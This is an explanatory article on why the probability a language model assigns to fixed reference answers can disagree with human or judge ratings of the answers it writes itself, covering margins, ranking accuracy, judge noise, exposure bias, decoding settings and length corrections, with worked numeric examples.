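# Why the probability a model gives to reference answers can disagree with how people judge the answers it writes

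## Two ways to score a model's answers

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. There are two main ways to evaluate a model's answers. In reference scoring, someone prepares answers in advance, and the evaluator computes the probability the model gives to each one. In generate-and-grade, the model writes its own answer, and a person or another model grades it. The two methods can give different verdicts even on the same questions.

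Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, illustrate the difference with the question "What is the second most common element in the solar system?" The right answer is helium. When the evaluator compares the probabilities of a few fixed options, helium has the highest probability and the model passes. When the model writes freely, it answers oxygen and describes how much of the Earth's crust consists of it. Both tests work as intended, but the first only compares answers that somebody else wrote, while the second evaluates the answer a user would have received.

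### The log-probability of an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, a program picks one of those tokens, appends it and runs the model again. To score an existing answer, an evaluator multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token in it.

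Suppose the reference answer to the question above is "It is helium." and that it splits into four tokens, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given everything before it | Natural log |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| helium | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| . | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Whole answer | 0.09 | −2.41 |

The probabilities multiply to 0.09 and the logs add up to −2.41, which is the log-probability of the answer. Evaluators work with logs because the probability of a long answer is too small for a computer to store comfortably. In symbols, for a prompt x and an answer y with tokens y₁ to yₘ:

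log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each token's probability is at most one, so adding a token can never raise the probability of the whole answer. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, and evaluators correct for this in several ways.

The computation takes a single call to the model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* how their widely used testing software does it. The program joins the prompt and the answer, drops the answer's last token (nothing after it needs predicting) and runs the model on the result. The model outputs next-token probabilities for every position at once, and the last m positions give the probabilities for the answer's m tokens. The program adds up the log-probabilities of the actual tokens. Feeding the model the reference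 answer's own earlier tokens is called teacher forcing. The probability of "helium" is therefore calculated with "It is" already in place, whether or not the model would have begun that way.

### Margin and ranking accuracy

A log-probability of −2.41 means little by itself, so most tests compare two answers to the same prompt. The chosen answer is the one that people, experts or another model labelled as better, and the other is the rejected answer. If the rejected answer here is "It is oxygen." and the model gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.125, with the other three probabilities unchanged, the answer's log-probability is −3.10.

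The margin is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer, here −2.41 − (−3.10) = 0.69. A difference of logs is the log of a ratio, and 0.69 is the log of 2, so the model gives the helium answer twice the probability of the oxygen answer. The margin is zero when the two answers are equally probable and negative when the rejected answer is more probable.

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the margin is positive. It ignores the margin's size, so a pair that the model orders correctly by a small margin counts as much as one with a large margin.

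What is a ranking accuracy of 72 percent a fact about, though? Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, treats it as an estimate of a probability. Picture a large population of prompts, each with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and think of the test set as a sample from it. If S is the score that the evaluator computes from the model, the quantity of interest is

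A = P[ S(x, y⁺) > S(x, y⁻) ]

for a pair drawn at random from that population. A model has no ranking accuracy as such. It has one for each population of pairs and each way of computing S, and a figure for mathematical explanations need not carry over to refusals of dangerous requests. The US standards agency draws a related line for benchmarks in general. NIST's *New Report*, a summary from February 2026, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first without differing significantly on the second.

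Each pair contributes either 0 or 1, so Li can apply Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its expected value. With K pairs and an observed ranking accuracy Â:

P( |Â − A| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Kε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 (for 95 percent confidence) and the error ε to 0.05 gives about 738 pairs. An error of 0.10 needs only 185 pairs, and an error of 0.02 needs 4,612. If a model orders 720 of 1,000 pairs correctly, its accuracy on the whole population of pairs lies between 67.7 and 76.3 percent, with at least 95 percent confidence. The bound is conservative. On a test of 5,120 pairs, it gives an error of 1.9 points, while resampling the data gives an estimate of about 1.2 or 1.3.

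The bound covers only the error that comes from sampling pairs at random. If annotators mislabelled a tenth of the pairs, a bigger test set would only give a more precise estimate of agreement with the faulty labels. The bound also doesn't help when the pairs are unlike the prompts the evaluator cares about, when the model saw them in training, when somebody tried several benchmarks and kept one with a favorable result, or when S is the wrong score for the purpose. It also requires the pairs to be drawn independently, so ten pairs built from one prompt don't count as ten separate draws.

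The average margin is harder to estimate than the ranking accuracy. The number of pairs required grows with the square of the range of possible margins, and that range can be wide because one rare token or one very long answer can produce a margin large enough to dominate the average.

### Generate-and-grade, step by step

Generate-and-grade involves more steps, and each one costs something or adds noise.

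Scoring by a judge starts with a set of prompts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes three common sets. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500, and in both the judge compares a model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, and the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. The prompts are a sample, like the pairs in reference scoring, so another sample would give a somewhat different result.

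Next, the evaluator chooses a decoding setting, the rule for turning probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a number called the temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero, sampling amounts to greedy decoding. The evaluator also caps the length of the answer. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) used typical settings, running AlpacaEval 2 at temperature 0.7 with at most 1,024 new tokens. Ayyagari's cap of 2,048 tokens cut off some of the longer Arena-Hard answers, so the judges graded those answers unfinished.

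Then the model writes, and with sampling it would write something different next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the resulting noise in two:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question

When two models face the same questions, the second part is usually the larger, and an evaluator can shrink it by averaging over several answers per question. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the analyst treats the two scores as unrelated, two models that each solve about half of the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

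After that someone has to grade. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023) used both kinds of grader. Five crowd workers looked at each pair of answers, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three of them agreed. The model GPT-4 also served as a judge and saw every pair twice with the order swapped, since judges can favour a position. The win rate then counts a tie as half a win:

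win rate = 100 × (wins + ties/2) / (wins + losses + ties)

A model with 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties has a win rate of 60 percent.

Human graders are slow and expensive. Model judges are cheaper, but they can require many calls. For n models and m prompts, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) counts mn calls for single ratings and mn(n − 1) for comparing every model with every other. With ten models and 500 prompts, that is 5,000 calls against 45,000, which is a good reason to compare each model with one fixed baseline instead. The price per call also varies, and a cheaper judge may be less reliable. In a test of web-app building, *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) reports a cost of $0.093 per graded workflow with GPT-5.2 as judge and $1.48 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 agreed with the other judges on only 33 to 39 percent of the steps, while human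 reviewers agreed with one another on 89 to 94 percent.

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same answers. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 repeatedly compare the same two sets of answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero. The verdict switched between win, tie and loss on 21.2 percent of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point between runs because the switches mostly cancelled out. Changing the instructions had a larger effect on the overall score, which fell by about four points when Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. Ayyagari's four judges flipped less often, at rates from 0.13 percent to about 10 percent on Arena-Hard. Part of the difference is probably that Yorke's two models were evenly matched, since verdicts flip mostly on close calls. So one judge's win rate over hundreds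 of prompts is fairly repeatable, much more so than its verdict on a single prompt.

Adding prompts doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge; only adding judges does. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) broke down the error in a safety test with three judges and traced 43.8 percent of the variance to differences between them, and less than half a percent to the wording of the instructions. Messing projects that going from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost.

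### Why anyone scores reference answers

Most of that list doesn't apply to reference scoring, which has no decoding setting, sampled answer or judge. The same model, prompt and answers give the same score each time, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Scoring a 300-token answer also takes only one pass through the model, whereas writing one takes about 300, one for each token. Lyu and colleagues say that testing frameworks rely on probabilities mainly because computing power is limited.

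Biderman and colleagues describe another problem, which more computing power would not solve. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being tested. Fixing the answers in advance avoids this problem but tests only those answers.

Some models also cannot yet answer questions usefully. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may well follow a question with another question, but its probabilities still carry information about what it has learned. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense in more than 100 languages, therefore scores base models by log-probabilities and instruction-tuned models by the answers they write.

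The probability of the correct answer can be the better measure for developers who compare small models early in training. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested many evaluation setups on 26 models of 2 billion parameters, at successive points in training. They wanted scores that rise as training goes on, are clearly above chance and rank the models consistently. When two setups differed only in the metric, the probability of the correct answer did better in 93 percent of comparisons and accuracy in 6 percent. On three larger models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 63 and 37 percent. Accuracy stays flat until the correct answer becomes more probable than the alternatives, while the probability shows the progress before that point. Qian and colleagues caution that an informative signal is not necessarily a valid measure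 of quality.

Reference scoring requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for the GPT-5 series. Outside evaluators can only use generate-and-grade for such a model.

### Option letters, option texts and whole replies

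Researchers use reference scoring for three rather different tests, and results from one do not transfer automatically to another.

The first method scores option letters. The prompt lists the possible answers as A, B, C and D, and the evaluator checks which letter has the highest probability as the next token. This takes only one model call per question, and answer length doesn't affect the score, but the model has to connect an answer with its label.

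Scoring full option texts removes that demand. The evaluator computes the log-probability of each answer's words, and the prompt either leaves the options out or lists them without letters. The scores then depend partly on how long each option is and how common its wording is, so evaluators often correct for both.

Scoring the option letters instead of the option texts can change whether a model looks competent. GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, got 72.4 percent on a set of easy school science questions when Biderman and colleagues scored the texts, but 26.5 percent when they scored the letters. Guessing gives about 25 percent. After reading the model's completions for this prompt style, they attributed the failure to the format. Mistral-7B did better with letters on the harder questions from the same collection, scoring 72.4 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for texts. Rankings can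 change too. Qian and colleagues found two setups that put six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, although those setups differed in more than the form of the options.

The remaining form compares a chosen reply with a rejected one, and each may be several paragraphs long. There may be no correct answer, only a better and a worse one, and guessing is right 50 percent of the time. Li applied this form to 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a public collection of such replies, using the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. Ranking accuracy rose from 61 percent for the smallest base model in the Qwen2.5 family to 77 percent for an instruction-tuned one with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy was higher on pairs about code and lower on pairs about safety and refusals. Li cautions that "likelihood is not preference", since a reply can be probable because its phrasing is common,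 without being more useful, safer or more correct.

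## What two fixed answers cannot reveal

A margin compares only two answers, but what a model writes depends on all the answers it could give and on the procedure that turns its probabilities into text. Most of the reasons why reference scoring and generate-and-grade can disagree are simple arithmetic, and a few invented models are enough to show them.

### Where the rest of the probability goes

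Suppose someone could sort every possible answer to a prompt into good and bad, and that three models divide their probability as follows.

| Model | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other good answers | All other bad answers | Margin | Share of sampled answers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 92% |
| B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 9% |
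| C | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.07 | −0.69 | 91% |

Models A and B both give the chosen answer twice the probability of the rejected one, so they have the same margin. But A writes a good answer 92 percent of the time, and B only 9 percent. Model C gives the rejected answer the higher probability, yet it writes good answers ten times as often as B. An evaluator choosing between B and C by ranking accuracy would pick B.

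The pair does set some limits. Let G be the probability that a sampled answer is good. The chosen answer is itself good and the rejected answer is itself bad, so

P(y⁺ | x) ≤ G ≤ 1 − P(y⁻ | x)

For models A and B, this puts G between 2 and 99 percent. Real answers give even weaker limits. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the limits exclude almost nothing. Testing more prompts doesn't help, because every new pair has the same gap.

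Margins are still informative. Whatever makes "It is helium." more probable than "It is oxygen." probably also makes "Helium, after hydrogen" more probable than "Oxygen, after hydrogen", so one pair can stand in for many similar ones. The arithmetic shows that disagreement is possible, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

The result of the comparison depends heavily on which bad answer the evaluator chose. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, study how models copy strings of zeros and ones. Perplexity is a standard measure of how improbable a text is under a model, based on the average log-probability per token. They prove, for a broad class of current language models, that if a model copies some string confidently at every length, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly with almost as low a perplexity.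 Their experiments compared a string of all zeros with one that was all zeros except for a one at the end. The predicted pattern appeared in a small model trained for the task and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

Suppose the reference answer is 999 zeros followed by a 1, and the model gives each zero a probability of 0.9999 and the final 1 a probability of 0.001. The average log-probability per token is −0.007, which is close to perfect, but greedy decoding gets the last digit wrong every time. If the rejected answer is 1,000 zeros, the margin is −6.9 and the test catches the error. If the rejected answer is wrong only in the first digit, the margin is about +9.2 (assuming the other probabilities stay the same) and the model passes. The test therefore works only if the evaluator happened to choose a rejected answer with the mistake the model makes.

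Words that come later in a reference answer can also cause disagreement. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, analyse tests of whether a model uses the right pronoun for a person. Reference scoring fills a blank in a sentence with each pronoun in turn and picks the version with the highest probability. In generate-and-grade, the model sees only the text before the blank and continues from there. If its next word is a pronoun that fits the blank, the two methods disagree with probability

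δ = 1 − P(p* | text before the blank) / (sum of P(p | text before the blank) over all the pronouns p)

where p* is the pronoun that reference scoring picked. Suppose "she" has a probability of 0.7 at the blank and "they" 0.3, and that the rest of the sentence has a probability of 0.001 after "she" and 0.003 after "they". The products are 0.0007 and 0.0009, so reference scoring picks "they". A model that samples the next word writes "she" 70 percent of the time, because the rest of the sentence doesn't exist yet. Disagreement is least likely when one pronoun dominates at the blank and reference scoring picks that same pronoun.

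### A model that writes noise and keeps its margin

An older argument takes the gap between scores and output to its extreme. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, present it for models that generate images and credit it to van den Oord and Dambre. Let p be an excellent model and q a model that produces only noise. Now build a third model, m, that uses p for 1 percent of its answers and q for the other 99 percent:

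m(y) = 0.01 p(y) + 0.99 q(y)

The noise term can't be negative, so m(y) is at least a hundredth of p(y). In logs:

log m(y) ≥ log p(y) − ln 100

The natural log of 100 is about 4.61, so the mixture loses at most 4.61 nats (the unit of natural logs) on any answer, however long. This is a modest loss for the 100-token answer above, which had a log-probability of about −69. Theis and colleagues note that the gap between two models can reach thousands of nats for small images of 32 by 32 pixels.

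If the noise model never produces either reference answer, both log-probabilities fall by exactly ln 100 and the margin between them does not change. The mixture then has the same ranking accuracy as the excellent model, even though 99 percent of its output is useless. Ranking accuracy would also stay the same if the mixture gave a stock refusal 99 percent of the time instead of noise, as long as neither reference answer is that refusal.

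It is worth following the mixture through an answer token by token. Suppose the noise model picks uniformly from 50,000 tokens and the excellent model gives the first reference token a probability of 0.5. Before that token, the excellent model has a weight of 1 percent in the mixture. After it, by Bayes' rule, the weight is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 / 50,000) = 0.996

Nearly all of the mixture's loss comes from the first token, after which it predicts almost exactly as the excellent model does. Once the evaluator supplies that one correct token, the model is past the point where it would usually have gone wrong.

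Theis and colleagues point out that the mixture would still do well at classification or at filling in missing parts of an image, because the input is fixed in those tasks and nearly all the weight moves to the good model. By the same reasoning, a language model that writes terrible answers can be very good at choosing between answers that someone else wrote. Its high score is a fair measure if it is used for that task.

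A model can also write well and give reference answers little probability. A lookup table that stores enough training images produces convincing pictures but gives new images very little probability. A chatbot that picks from stored excellent replies could satisfy every user and still score badly on a reference reply it hasn't stored. If these stored replies replace the noise in the mixture, 99 percent of the answers are excellent, and the loss is again at most 4.61 nats. So a model with a small loss in log-probability could almost always write noise or almost always write well.

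*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an even simpler case in which a model scores very badly on log-probability but its output is fine. Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes" 1 percent of the time and "no" otherwise. A training set of 50 examples has about a 60 percent chance of containing no "yes", and a model fitted to such a set gives "yes" a probability of zero. Its expected log-probability on new data is then minus infinity, although its answer, "no", is correct 99 percent of the time.

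Chen and colleagues propose measuring coverage instead. Coverage is poor when many answers in the data are at least N times less probable under the model than under the process that produced the data. They prove that coverage determines how well a model does when it writes about N answers and a grader keeps the best one. In their experiments on a graph puzzle, the usual average based on log-probabilities kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

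Nobody deliberately builds a chatbot that mixes in 99 percent noise, so this example leaves open whether the disagreement matters for real models. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which image models with better log-likelihoods were also better at fooling human observers. They caution that this correlation might not hold elsewhere, because the images were small patches and all the models had the same kind of training objective. More recently, *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that image models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse scores for realism.

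A milder example for text comes from *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned small models to write Nepali in Latin letters, with three training runs each. Llama-3.2-3B gave the reference answers more probability than Qwen2.5-3B did in every run, but the two models' own answers overlapped with the references about equally, with scores of 30.51 and 30.61. Overlap is a crude measure of quality, and human readers might have noticed a difference it missed.

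### Teacher forcing and compounding error

Under teacher forcing, the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Suppose that on correct prefixes it gets the next token right 98 percent of the time. If successes are independent, the share of flawless 50-token answers is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examines how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to a given level. If errors are independent and the model doesn't correct them, a model with per-step accuracy p reaches a success rate s at a length of about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For a success rate of one half, that length is 34 steps at 98 percent accuracy, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent, so a gain of less than two percentage points in per-step accuracy makes it 20 times longer.

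Independence is a strong assumption, though. The 98 percent is an average over many answers, and the share of flawless answers depends on how the errors are spread. An average of 98 percent per token could mean that 2 percent of the answers are wrong at every token and the rest are flawless, or that every 50-token answer contains exactly one error and none are flawless.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the independent-error formula is the wrong one for language models. Drawing on other people's experiments, they say that only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context, that errors cluster, and that models often correct themselves. They propose separate error rates for k key tokens and for the remaining n − k:

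P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Splitting the tokens into two groups doesn't by itself raise the predicted reliability of long answers. If a 50-token answer has five key tokens, with an error rate of 10 percent on those and 0.1 percent on the rest, the formula predicts that 56 percent of such answers will be flawless. A uniform error rate with the same average gives 58 percent. The predicted improvement comes from assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If a 500-token answer still has only five, 36 percent of answers are flawless, compared with 0.4 percent at the same uniform rate. Arbuzov and colleagues present this slow growth as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark.

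In ordinary prose, "flawless" is also too strict a standard, because a model will usually depart from the reference within a few words, and most departures are just different wordings. Until the first departure, the model's own prefix is identical to the reference prefix, so teacher forcing changes nothing. It leaves out what the model would write after that, so it can't show whether the text recovers or gets worse, which is what matters in practice.

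Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, expect it to get worse. Exposure bias is the name for the mismatch between training on correct prefixes and writing from one's own. They treat it as a problem of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert but has only ever practised in situations the expert got into. If ε is the average error per token on correct prefixes, the total excess error R over an answer of T tokens satisfies

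Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

The lower limit applies if errors don't cause further errors, and the upper limit if each one makes everything after it wrong. With ε = 0.02 and T = 50, the limits are 1 and 50. Arora and colleagues had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue 20,000 passages from Wikipedia up to a length of 512 tokens, and compared its predictions with those of a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia. The accumulated error grew almost as fast as the square of the length. Log-perplexity on reference text had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on correct prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per token when the model wrote its own text.

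He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had reached a much milder conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They gave a model trained on Wikipedia either a human-written prefix or one it had written itself, then compared the quality of its short continuations. If errors compound, the human prefix should help, and it should help more as prefixes get longer. With prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, the two quality scores stayed within half a percent of each other on the main measure. The method could detect damage, since shuffling the words of the human prefix lowered quality by 6 to 10 percent. Even after a shuffled prefix, the model went back to writing reasonable text.

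The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because He and colleagues graded short continuations after short prefixes, while Arora and colleagues added up small differences in probability over hundreds of tokens. A text can drift far from what the comparison model would have written and still read acceptably at any given point. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) finds drift outside GPT-2 too, in a model for images and text that was learning to imitate a larger one. The gap between the model's error on its own prefixes and its error on reference prefixes widened with length.

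The evidence of compounding is stronger for tasks where one mistake ruins the result. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total while looking up one number per turn. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had fewer than half of its runs entirely right. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, and larger models were just as vulnerable. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer, so newer training methods can remove at least some compounding error.

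Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also reject a constant error rate for long repetitive calculations. They propose that small inaccuracies inside the model build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Two numbers, a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, were enough to predict the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on most of the tasks they tried. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) finds that longer responses are generally less accurate at every level of question difficulty. This is consistent with errors compounding, but a model may also write more because it has already gone wrong.

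A correct prefix can also supply the answer by itself. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined systems meant to turn brain recordings into sentences. Researchers usually test these systems with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct words so far. On the standard dataset, the systems scored about as well when random noise replaced the recordings, because a language model can guess many of the next words from the previous ones without any brain signal. Tests of models with edited facts run a similar risk.

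### Decoding settings

Changing the decoding setting leaves the margin as it was, but the written answers can change completely. At temperature θ, a program raises each token's probability to the power 1/θ and rescales the results to add up to one. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, Veličković and colleagues write the new probability of the first as

p^(1/θ) / [ p^(1/θ) + (1 − p)^(1/θ) ]

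Suppose a good one-token answer has a probability of 0.6 and a bad one has 0.4:

| Decoding setting | Good answer | Bad answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Greedy | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

If the good answer had started with a probability of 0.4, the same temperature settings would have lowered it to 0.31 and then to zero. Lowering the temperature increases the lead of whichever answer is already more probable.

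With longer answers, greedy decoding may never produce the model's most probable answer. Suppose the first token is X with a probability of 0.6 or Y with a probability of 0.4. Ten equally probable endings can follow X, but only one can follow Y. The answer starting with Y then has a probability of 0.4, and each answer starting with X has a probability of 0.06. If the Y answer is the chosen one and an X answer is the rejected one, the margin is 1.9 in favor of the chosen answer. Greedy decoding still always starts with X, so it never produces the chosen answer.

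Arora and colleagues measured the effect of decoding on GPT-2. The error per token on correct prefixes doesn't depend on the decoding setting. The extra error when GPT-2 wrote from its own prefixes was 61 percent with greedy decoding, 39 percent with sampling at temperature 1 and 25 percent at temperature 1.2. With greedy decoding, one passage about a naval blockade repeated the same sentence over and over. More randomness reduced repetition in GPT-2, but it wouldn't necessarily help a current chatbot, or a task with only one right answer.

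The gap between the models also depends on how many attempts each gets. Model B from the first table writes a good answer only 9 percent of the time, but if it writes 30 answers and a reliable grader picks the best, the chance of getting a good one is 1 − 0.91³⁰, or 94 percent. Model A needs only two attempts to exceed that. An evaluator who allows 30 attempts would therefore see little difference between the models, even if they differ greatly for a user who gets one answer.

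### When the two measures must agree

The reference probabilities and the judged quality of sampled answers must agree closely when the two references cover nearly everything the model would write. The limits on G given earlier are 1 − P(y⁺) − P(y⁻) apart, so they converge as the pair's total probability approaches one. If the pair holds 98 percent of the probability and the chosen answer is twice as probable as the rejected one, a sampled answer is good between 65 and 67 percent of the time. Questions with a few one-word options can come close to this, and an evaluator can check by adding up the options' probabilities before rescaling them. Even here, ranking accuracy counts the pair as a full success, while sampling still gives a bad answer about a third of the time. With greedy decoding and one-token options, the model would give the chosen answer every time.

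The references can also cover very little and still be representative. If good and bad answers outside the pair have the same ratio of probabilities as the pair itself, then

G / (1 − G) = P(y⁺ | x) / P(y⁻ | x)

and a margin of 0.69 means that 67 percent of sampled answers are good. The pair alone can't confirm this. The evaluator has to sample some answers and grade them, at least once, to find out whether the pairs are representative.

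A stronger condition concerns the whole distribution of answers. If a model's probabilities for complete answers are close enough to those of a good writer, no set of answers can be much more common in one than in the other, so the model will write bad answers about as rarely as the writer does. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that ordinary training on log-probabilities can achieve this. With n complete demonstrations and a finite set Π of candidate models that includes the right one, the squared distance between the two distributions is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

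2 log(|Π| / δ) / n

The length of the answers doesn't appear in this bound, so the quadratic growth in the upper limit above is a worst case that enough data can avoid. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) makes the related point that a model with enough capacity can match its training distribution even though it trained only on correct prefixes. But a good margin on a set of pairs doesn't show that a model matches that distribution.

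Comparing a model before and after training requires less. If training raises the probability of every good answer by the same factor relative to every bad one, the margin and the odds of a good answer rise together. If such training doubles the ratio for model B, its margin goes from 0.69 to 1.39 and its share of good answers from 9 to about 17 percent. Both measures improve, even though most of its answers are still bad. But if training moves probability to answers outside the pair, the margin can grow while the written answers get worse.

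## How length and wording change the score

The helium and oxygen answers had four tokens each, so length gave neither an advantage. When two answers differ in length, the choice of length correction can change which one scores higher.

### Four formulas

The raw sum is the uncorrected log-probability of the whole answer, log P(y | x). Biderman and colleagues warn that the option with the highest raw sum may often be the shortest one.

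The per-token average divides the raw sum by m, the number of tokens in the answer:

log P(y | x) / m

Different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so some evaluators divide the score by the answer's length in bytes, which is the same for every model.

The mutual-information score subtracts the log-probability that the answer has without the prompt:

log P(y | x) − log P(y)

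A reply such as "I don't know" is fairly probable after almost any question. Subtracting log P(y), the reply's log probability without the question, removes that advantage. Evaluators estimate log P(y) by replacing the prompt with an empty string or a placeholder such as "Answer:". Askell and colleagues used this adjusted score in their 2021 test of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The implicit reward applies to models that have been through preference training, which uses chosen and rejected answers to make a model's outputs more preferred. It compares the trained model with the starting model, the one that existed before this training:

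β [ log P_trained(y | x) − log P_start(y | x) ]

Here β is a positive constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose the chosen answer has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −60, and the rejected answer has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −20. Without the prompt, their log-probabilities are −100 and −22.

| Score | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
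| Raw sum | −60 | −20 | −40 |
| Per-token average | −1.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information | 40 | 2 | 38 |

The rejected answer scores higher on the raw sum and lower on the other two scores. The implicit reward compares the trained model with the model it started from. If the starting model gave the chosen answer a log-probability of −58 and the rejected answer −17, their implicit rewards are −2β and −3β. The chosen answer then scores higher, although training made both answers less probable.

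Averaging the log-probability over tokens corrects for the raw sum's preference for short answers, but it can favor padded ones. Suppose the rejected answer has ten tokens and a summed log-probability of −20, so its average is −2, below the chosen answer's −1.5. Adding ten very predictable tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.1, lowers the sum to −21 but raises the average to −1.05, which is higher than the chosen answer's. For this reason, some studies of preference training report ranking accuracy both with and without a length correction.

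### The same answers, rescored

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, applied these formulas to multiple-choice tests, using the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. The largest GPT-3 model had these accuracies, in percent:

| Test | Raw sum | Per-token average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
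| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |

The same model's accuracy on OpenBookQA ranges from a third to well over half, depending on the scoring formula. For this model, the mutual information formula was best or tied for best on 10 of the 16 test sets, but it was the worst of the three formulas on HellaSwag and ARC Easy.

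The reasons seem to lie in how people built the tests. The wrong endings in HellaSwag came from GPT-2, and many are on topic but strangely worded. Subtracting log P(y) removes this strangeness from the score. In ARC Easy, the right answers are often stock phrases, which have a high probability in any context, so subtraction takes away their advantage. In OpenBookQA, the common phrases are mostly wrong answers, so subtraction helps. When Holtzman and colleagues ignored the question and picked the option with the highest probability after a neutral phrase, they got only 10.6 percent right, against 25 percent for guessing.

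The effects of length and wording on the score are much easier to see after a test than to predict beforehand. An evaluator who tries three scoring formulas and reports only the one that gives the best result has tuned the test to the model.

Holtzman and colleagues also suggest why dividing by length works. If most tokens are about equally frequent, an answer's length roughly tracks how improbable it is without the prompt. In the worked pair, the unconditional scores are −2.5 and −2.2 per token, so log P(y) is nearly proportional to length and the two corrections agree.

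### What the corrected scores say about sampling

A raw sum of −20 means that a model sampled at temperature 1 would write exactly that answer about twice in a billion attempts. It would write the answer at −60 about 9 times in 10²⁷ attempts. The model would therefore write the rejected answer about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as often as the chosen one, whichever answer scores higher after a correction.

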